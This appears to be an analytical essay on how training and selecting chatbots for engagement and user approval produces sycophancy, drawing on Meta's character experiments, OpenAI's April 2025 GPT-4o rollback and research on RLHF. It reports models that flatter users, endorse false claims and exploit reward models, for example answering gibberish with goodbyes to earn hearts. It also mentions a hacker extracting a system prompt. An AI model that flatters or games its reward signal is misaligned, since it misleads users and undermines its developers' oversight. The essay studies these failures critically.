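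$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i}.$$

$Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ engaged on day $d$ and 0 otherwise. $S_i$ is the user's total use over the test, such as the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero.

The table gives the post-launch lifts that Nie and colleagues report, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show the win rate, which is how often a reward model rated the new version's answer above the old version's answer to the same message. A win rate of 50% means the two versions did equally well.

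| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' messages | Win rate, internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
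| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions had a positive lift. This is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six versions rose on both, and only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) rose significantly on both. If each lift had lasted and each test had used the previous version as its baseline, the eight lifts would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Nie and colleagues report no group that stayed on an early version throughout, so nobody can check these totals against a direct comparison. They also say that the product's growth in engagement over the period was not entirely due to model updates.

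Some of the lift came from pictures and had little to do with how the model talked. V9 could draw a picture when a user asked for one, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, the same as V9's entire lift in breadth. V10 began adding pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's gain.

Even with random assignment, comparing depth between models can mislead, because depth counts only the users who engage, and each model influences who they are. Suppose Meta gives each model to 1,000 people. With the old model, 500 of them chat and send 20 messages each. With the new one, 500 similar people also send 20 messages each, and another 50 who wouldn't have chatted with the old model send 5 each. Depth falls from 20 to about 18.6, a drop of 6.8%, though nobody wrote less. Messages per assigned user, which counts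 everyone, rises by 2.5%.

The error can also go the other way, because a model that drives away 50 light users will raise depth even if the remaining users write no more. This is unlikely to explain the 18% and 19% rises for V11 and V13, since breadth also rose. V12's 2.9% fall is small enough that a change in who engaged could account for part of it, although its breadth was flat, so there were probably few newcomers.

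### What went wrong with V12

V12 was the best version Meta had made by the reward model's scores on users' messages, and its answers beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell. On messages from internal testers, V12's reward-model win rate against the previous version was only 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had learned to score well on the kind of conversations best represented in the reward model's training data, and had shifted toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably. Their other results show that such scores can carry over poorly to new chats. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from November exactly half the time, no better than chance.

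After V12, Meta aimed to keep the win rate at about 60% and below 65%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. V14 exceeded that limit, with a win rate of 68.1% on users' messages, and had the largest gain in breadth of any version, although the paper presents V13 to V15 as proof that the limit works. V11 had also exceeded 65%, before the limit existed. The gap between the two rates fits the results better, at 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and 3 for V11, but one failure isn't enough to establish either rule.

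V12 shows that a live test can correct a reward model. Within a week, Meta found that users' preferences differed from its reward model's scores. But if V12 had flattered users and they had liked it, engagement depth would presumably have risen and Meta would have counted the version as a success.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Meta had models that predicted users' thumbs-up and replies. In a small study, these models' scores mostly agreed with those of Meta's main reward model. Nie and colleagues still decided against using the predictive models directly in reinforcement learning, because they found several ways a chatbot could exploit them.

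Users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them a good night. A model trained on those clicks learns to favor pleasantries. Nie and colleagues call this flattery and connect it to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. The connection is fairly loose, since wishing someone a good night tells them nothing false. The finding does show that users can reward an answer for its timing, regardless of its content.

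Users also tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then click it when they get a concrete answer. A model that predicts clicks therefore scores the question too low, even if the later answer depended on it. For the candle seller in the earlier example, "How many subscribers do you have now?" might be the most useful reply but get no thumbs-up.

Context can also bias the prediction model. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer. It can also detect that a user was already happy before the latest answer. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of any of these biases.

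Meta still uses predicted replies and thumbs-up to help choose which answers go into the supervised training data, where Nie and colleagues consider these signals less open to exploitation. Users' approval therefore still shapes the model, though less strongly. The main reward model also depends on annotators who choose the more engaging answer, and annotators may like flattery as much as users do.

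In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment at Meta on training the company's general assistant, Meta AI, directly on user feedback. Users can put a heart on an answer, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to two others, for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They made three candidate models that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

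In a live test with at least a million prompts per group, the highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and the lower one by 9.7%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a 28% lift means about 280 more hearts per million answers. The 9.7% lift was only just significant, and the true margin of error is probably wider than the one Han and colleagues calculated. They randomised users but treated every prompt as independent, although one person may give many hearts.

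The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. At the highest weight, 2.8% of them included "bye", compared with 0.7% at baseline, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish and the model repeatedly replied with goodbyes. Answers from both heart-trained candidates contained about half as many follow-up questions as those from the baseline.

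The helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28 at the highest weight. Han and colleagues report this as a drop of 16%, but the percentage means little because scores of this kind have no natural zero. By the formula for reward models given earlier, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it affects answers in general, while hearts remain extremely rare. The live test measured hearts, the signal that the training had rewarded, but not helpfulness, so by itself it would have favoured the most cheerful candidate.

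Han and colleagues also found that their heart model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. This is closer to sycophancy than the preference for farewells is, because a reward model that can't recognise false answers can't penalise the ones that please users. The experiment gives stronger evidence about tone than CharacterFlywheel does, because the three candidates shared the rest of their training.

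### What else changed in Meta's characters

The characters became more positive as well as more engaging. Nie and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of the characters' answers, and the share rated positive rose from about 45% to 60%. They present this as a change over all fifteen versions, but their full results give figures only from V1 (47.3%) to V8 (63.0%). More than half of the rise came before the public launch, when Meta relied mainly on annotators, so the A/B tests that followed can explain less than half of it.

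Over roughly the same period, the share of answers with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, though the fall was smaller on a broader set of prompts, from about 27% to 16%. Most users would probably welcome both changes.

None of these figures measures sycophancy. An answer that calls the candle plan bold would count as positive, and one that works out the $2 margin might not. Fewer preachy answers could mean less moralising or fewer warnings. A character that follows its instructions more closely will also flatter more if its creator asked for constant encouragement. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Irvine and colleagues checked whether the characters agreed with false claims, gave good advice or left users better off.

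Standard benchmarks show some loss of ability. V7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta had started from, scored 68.0%. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, V7 scored 66.6% and Llama scored 86.0%. Later versions recovered part of the loss in mathematics, reaching 58.7% by V14, but their MBPP score dropped to 55.8%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge ended slightly above Llama's. These results don't show that training for engagement makes models less capable in general, and a character that programs poorly may still give sound advice on other subjects.

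A small experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests how a chatbot's tone can build on itself. They wanted fewer emojis, so they hid all emojis from the reward model. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. They didn't test praise, but if gushing praise spreads in the same way, removing the reward for it won't be enough, because the old conversations will still contain it.

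### Live tests published in 2026

More recent experiments confirm that one measure of engagement can rise while another falls. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a deployed chatbot with about 6,700 users in each group. Users of the new version were 2.15 percentage points more likely to return the next day, but their sessions were 19% shorter and their total active time was unchanged. Shorter sessions and more frequent returns would fit a chatbot that gets to the point. But a measure of positive affect also rose, from 4.77 to 5.49, so they would also fit a chatbot that was simply more pleasant.

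The effect of a friendlier manner also depends on what people came for. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a language-model platform in which a "relational persona" increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. Among people whose first session was social, the number of exchanges rose by 17 to 18%, with little effect on what the platform produced for them. People who first came to explore a subject didn't return significantly more often. The large lifts from Chai and Meta's characters may therefore not carry over to a chatbot that people use mainly for information.

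Meta has since tried to predict the results of A/B tests before running them. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, studied 27 live experiments on a general assistant that can use tools. Each experiment took seven days and used up scarce traffic, so teams had more candidates than they could test. Li and colleagues ranked the candidates by first having each one answer the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations. A classifier estimated from each answer how likely the user would be to start a new session within six hours. A formula then combined the average of these estimates with a few other facts about the candidate, such as whether it belonged to a more capable class of model than the current model.

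They fixed the formula and then checked it against 113 later comparisons. Of its 75 definite predictions, 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction; in the other 17, the live test found no significant difference. The classifier's score alone was right in 24 of 72 predictions and pointed in the wrong direction in 31. All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability classes, a difference the formula corrects for. When both models belonged to the same class, the formula was right in 25 of 42 definite predictions and the score alone in 23 of 40. Teams mostly use the tool for same-class comparisons, between training checkpoints or different system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation).

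A tool like this strengthens selection for engagement, because a company that can predict engagement offline can choose among many more candidates. The live test that follows is a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it also measures engagement.

Li and colleagues write that "Engagement is not user welfare" and that the score should never determine a launch. But the score can still determine which candidates get a live test, so a candidate that would have helped users but scored poorly might never reach them. The study covers only completed experiments, so it can't show how often this happens.

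## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published no figures from the A/B test that preceded its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Outsiders have had to rely on the company's own explanations and on journalists who talked to its staff. OpenAI published a short statement at the end of April and a longer post-mortem on 2 May. In November the New York Times published the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

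### How OpenAI chose HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations with some users. One version, which employees called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

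OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. It wrote that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but gave no result for return visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI had started tracking how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive the research was.

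Choosing the best of several results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a company tests five identical candidates on 160,000 users each, and half of the users return on a given day. The top candidate will beat the average of the five by about 0.15 percentage points by chance. HH's lead may have been far larger, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed it.

Users' approval influenced both the training and the choice between candidates, and it's unclear which influence mattered more. If OpenAI trained all the finalists on thumbs ratings, they may all have been sycophantic, and the A/B test may have made little difference. If only HH had that training, the test picked the one candidate that OpenAI should have rejected. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists describe the candidates that lost.

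### The doubts before release

HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account. The company wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. It also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but it never became a formal finding.

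The difference matters for judging the decision. If a manager hears only that the tone is off, they have to weigh a few colleagues' taste against data from many users, whereas hearing that the model is sycophantic tells them why the data might be misleading.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions alone were enough reason to hold back a model with good evaluations and good A/B results. It launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". This is the best-supported part of the account, because the journalists and the company agree on it and the company had good reason to prefer a more flattering version.

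The influence of daily return visits on the decision is much less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, published in February 2026, states that management overrode the warning because engagement metrics took priority. That goes further than the investigation it draws on, whose term "performance metrics" could mean return visits, thumbs ratings or users' choices between two answers. No source reports how OpenAI weighed these measures against each other.

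### Four days in public

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release notes, it promised better timing in what the model saved to memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model "more proactive". OpenAI didn't mention training on users' ratings in the notes. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also admitted that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

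Users started complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and the chatbot answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to The Decoder. These users were trying to elicit flattery and presumably posted the most absurd replies, so the examples show how extreme the flattery could be but not how common it was.

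The users who complained most loudly may have differed from the average user in the test. Another possible explanation is that test users could see only their own conversations. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may enjoy it, but enjoy it less after learning online that ChatGPT has said the same to everyone else. An A/B test that gives a model to a small share of users would miss this reaction, because few of them would compare their conversations. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

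After two days of monitoring early usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post Altman wrote on Tuesday, saying that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. OpenAI has never claimed that people used ChatGPT less while HH was live. From what is publicly known, the measures that favoured HH before the launch could still have favoured it on the day OpenAI withdrew it.

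### The system prompt

The system prompt may also have caused some of the flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing this message. He said it included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe" (Fortune, 2025). Such an instruction could make a model more sycophantic without any change to its training.

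OpenAI didn't list the original prompt among the causes in its post-mortem and mentioned prompts only as a quick fix. During the rollback, The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, had argued that prompting can't remove sycophancy once fine-tuning has built it into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The rollback is only weak support for his argument, because OpenAI began it within a day of changing the prompt and had little time to see how well the new prompt worked.

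OpenAI also hasn't said whether users in the A/B test got HH with the same prompt as the public. If they didn't, the company released a different product from the one it tested, which would partly explain why test users approved of HH but the public reacted with anger.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

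According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also worsened it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

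A simple model shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can cause trouble together. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Suppose only two answers are possible, a useful one and a flattering one, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. The best trade-off between reward and penalty then gives the flattering answer with probability

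$$P(\text{flattering}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\beta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the useful answer's lead in total reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table uses invented numbers. The lead starts at 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.1, and each of three changes to training cuts the lead by 0.2.

| Changes made | Lead of the useful answer ($\Delta$) | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7% |
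| Any one | 0.3 | 4.7% |
| Any two | 0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

An engineer who tests each change separately will find about one flattering answer in twenty, which is easy to overlook. With all three changes together, most answers are flattering, so separate tests can't show that a combination is safe. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, but didn't test it for sycophancy. The company hasn't disclosed its training algorithm or the size of any of these effects, so the example shows only that its diagnosis is plausible.

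Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH found a single cause, which was that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. The post-mortem attributes the problem to several changes and describes this as an early assessment. OpenAI could test how much each change contributed by retraining HH several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version was. It has published no such experiment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

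### Why the checks missed it

None of the checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI says that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch it, and that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals". The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (copying the user's manner), but hadn't yet made this work part of the release process.

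Sycophancy was a known risk before the update. OpenAI's Model Spec already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on its own at the time of the update.

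People did like HH, and a larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more certain of that. OpenAI lacked a measurement of the answers themselves, which it could have made offline or on a sample of conversations from the test.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with its predecessor from late March, which employees called GG. OpenAI described the restored model as giving "more balanced responses". But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

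GG is presumably the update of 27 March, the only one from late March in the release notes. OpenAI described it there as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. Early testers thought it better understood what they meant, and it used slightly fewer emojis. At the end of April, eWeek traced the flattery to this update rather than the one OpenAI had just withdrawn. Nobody has published measurements comparing the sycophancy of GG, HH and the version before them, so the case against GG rests on Altman's remark and users' impressions.

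If GG was already too sycophantic, comparing each candidate with its predecessor is a poor safeguard. A new model that flatters as much as the current one will show no difference in an A/B test, and it will pass even a dedicated sycophancy test that only requires it to be no worse. Going back one version likewise undoes only the latest increase in sycophancy. OpenAI would have needed a fixed standard, or an older model for comparison, to notice a gradual increase.

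GG's return also limits how much harm anyone can attribute to HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The journalists don't sort the cases by version, and the crises may have had causes other than the chatbot. But they describe the chatbot acting as a yes-man for some people throughout the spring and summer, and HH was the default for only about four days, so HH alone can't account for the problem.

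### Training on side-by-side choices

An older practice at OpenAI might explain why GG was sycophantic too. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that a shift towards user feedback in training had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also raised engagement. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a reprint of that article, describes the feedback as controversial. Low (2025) reposted the article's longer text, which contains the details, on his blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

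According to people involved in training the models, OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that a language model first learns the users' preferences, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This is a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, with ordinary users instead of paid annotators supplying the preferences.

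Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Schechner and colleagues report that this success led engineers to keep using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

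A model may win more votes without doing better in science because it writes more clearly or works out faster what the user wants, rather than because it flatters them. Nobody can tell from LM Arena votes which it was, because the site's visitors make the same kind of quick choice as the users whose preferences went into the training. OpenAI seems to have had trouble telling too. In its release notes for the August 2024 GPT-4o update, it wrote that experiments and feedback showed users tended to prefer the new version. It added that it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a research problem.

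LUPO would also help explain an apparent inconsistency in OpenAI's statements. At the end of April, the company wrote as if it routinely trained its models with signals such as thumbs ratings, but a few days later it called the thumbs signal an addition in the April update. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. If the Journal's sources are right, users' preferences had already shaped GPT-4o through side-by-side choices, and the April update added thumbs ratings.

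Schechner and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI used LUPO for HH or GG in particular, and the post-mortem mentions side-by-side choices only as a measure in A/B tests. The evidence for LUPO comes from unnamed people who worked on the model. Their involvement and the technical detail they give make the account more credible, but no published data support it.

If OpenAI did train HH on side-by-side choices as well as thumbs ratings, then the model had learned to raise two of the three kinds of data in its A/B tests. The third, usage patterns, would be the most independent of that training. No source says that OpenAI trained HH directly on return visits, yet four employees say those rose as well. People seem to have liked HH enough to come back the next day, so it probably hadn't just learned to collect votes and clicks.

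### Engagement over safety, or misread feedback?

Schechner and colleagues report that families of ChatGPT users who killed themselves or became delusional have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety with GPT-4o. The lawsuits concern the model in general, but the release of HH fits the accusation. HH brought people back more often, return visits had become an important measure, and OpenAI overruled the team responsible for judging the model's manner. Some staff had already warned about training on user signals.

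OpenAI says that it misread users' feedback. It wrote that it builds its models for users, but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". By this account, the company took users' approval as a sign that HH was more helpful and didn't realise how much of that approval was a response to flattery.

Several facts count in OpenAI's favor. HH was among the best candidates on the safety evaluations, and no source describes a failed safety test that managers chose to ignore. The company also withdrew the model within days even though test users had been returning to it more often, which suggests that it didn't care only about return visits. But the withdrawal came amid public ridicule, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody had complained. The company also went back to a version that its chief executive had found too sycophantic.

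Knowing the size of the effects would help, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much HH raised return visits, how many users tried it or how long the test ran. If the rise was tiny, users' ratings and preferences probably drove the decision, and the misreading becomes more believable. A large rise would have been hard for a growing company to give up. One person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that user signals produced "a 'wow' bump" in engagement. But that remark described the general approach, and the engagement figures came from internal dashboards of daily active users. Those totals also rise when a product adds features or becomes better known, so they can't be used to estimate HH's effect.

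The two explanations overlap, because a team that believes return visits prove usefulness can pursue engagement in good faith. They differ over what the people who approved HH knew. The accusation is fair if those people understood that the model was sycophantic and released it because users came back more often, but if they heard only that its tone was slightly off, OpenAI's account is closer to the truth. The Slack channel messages and the records of the launch decision would probably show what they knew, but OpenAI has published neither.

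## What models learn when they are trained on users' approval

Outsiders can't retrain HH without users' ratings to see how much those ratings contributed to its flattery. Researchers have instead worked out what training on users' approval should do in theory, studied which answers people prefer, and trained other models this way. Most of these experiments used small or old models, and some used simulated users.

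### How a reward changes a model's answers

The earlier example of combined changes to GPT-4o's training gave the best trade-off between reward and penalty for just two answers, which the starting model was equally likely to give. The general formula covers any set of answers. Take the starting model's probability of giving each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

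$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. If $\beta$ is 1 and the primary reward signal is −1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, agreement has a weight of $0.3 \times e^{-1}$, or about 0.11, against 0.7 for correction. Training therefore reduces the rate of agreement to about 14%.

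Now the company adds a user-approval signal, which gives +2 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. It weights the primary signal at 60% and the new one at 40%, so agreeing earns $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$. After training, the model agrees about 34% of the time. Training on the primary signal alone cut agreement by more than half, but training now increases agreement because approval makes up more than a third of the reward.

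These numbers are invented, and the example simplifies a good deal. It gives every correction the same reward, although a real model might learn to correct people in a way they like. It also assumes that the primary signal reflects that the claim is false, that the two signals are on comparable scales, and that training reaches the best trade-off exactly.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the mixed reward would raise agreement to 76%, while the primary signal alone would nearly eliminate it. Training can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a model's usual behaviour. By the formula given earlier, a reward model would learn the reward lead of 0.2 from people who chose the agreeing answer over the correcting one only 55% of the time.

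Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a false claim, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and its correcting answers. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

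$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. It changes little in a model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. With the mixed reward and $\beta = 1$, a model that starts at 30% agreement gains about 4 percentage points, and one that starts at 1% gains only 0.2. Training therefore has little effect on how a model responds to a factual error it reliably corrects, but the model's answers about whether a candle business will succeed may be much less consistent, and so easier to change.

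Because the averages are taken over exponentiated rewards, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the rest are charming enough to score +3. Agreeing answers then score worse on average, at −0.6. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 10$), training lowers agreement from 30% to about 29%. With a weak one ($\beta = 1$), training raises agreement to 50%, and most of the agreeing answers are charming ones. A company that trains lightly on approval and sees sycophancy fall therefore can't assume that more training would reduce it further.

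### What people choose when they compare answers

Whether agreement earns a higher reward depends on what people prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, all else being equal.

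The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that Sharma and colleagues had held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favored truthful answers, so their preference for agreement becomes a problem only when an answer can't both agree with the user and be truthful.

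Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. Then they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer endorsed the claim more than the other answer did, and subtracted the share in which it endorsed the claim less.

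They did this for HH-RLHF, for votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), and for Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
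| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. In all three datasets, the two answers most often endorsed the user equally, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is the best evidence against blaming sycophancy on human preferences in general.

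The results are less reassuring about chatbots' own users. The largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena's voters, who favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Such claims can arise when someone asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel. Even a small average preference can have a large effect after training, as the 55% example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these choices, so they don't know how much of the preference a model would learn.

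The datasets may differ because different people judged the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim tends to prefer the answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. Chatbot Arena visitors and ChatGPT users both judge answers to their own prompts.

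The effect of higher stakes also fits this conjecture. The preference for agreement was stronger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3% versus 7.8%), but weaker in HH-RLHF (2.9% versus 12.5%). However, the three datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and the models they compare, so testing the conjecture still requires an experiment in which users and independent raters judge the same answers.

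### Public voting on LM Arena

LM Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, which gives companies a reason to please users even before they run their own tests. A company can train a model on users' choices, as OpenAI did with the versions of GPT-4o that did well on the site, or it can test several versions and publish the one that wins most.

Agreement with the user can explain only some of the votes. In 51.8% of the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, both answers endorsed the user's claim equally, so voters must have chosen for other reasons, possibly clarity, length, formatting or accuracy.

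A leaderboard can correct for such features with the same kind of regression that Sharma and colleagues used. For a single feature, such as length, the chance that model $A$'s answer beats model $B$'s becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma(f_A - f_B))}},$$

where $f$ is the length of each answer, $\gamma$ is the advantage that extra length brings, and $s$ is the model's strength once length no longer counts. Ranking models by $s$ removes the reward for padding an answer. It does nothing about flattery, because a short answer can flatter as well as a long one.

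Correcting for agreement in the same way would be harder. If $f$ measured only agreement, the correction would also remove credit for agreeing with users who were right. To avoid this, the leaderboard's operators would first have to establish which users were wrong, and for most personal questions nobody has checked whether the user was right.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies other systematic problems with Chatbot Arena's rankings and suggests that some may have emerged gradually, as design choices and concessions to large providers accumulated. A high rank is therefore an imperfect measure even of visitors' preferences.

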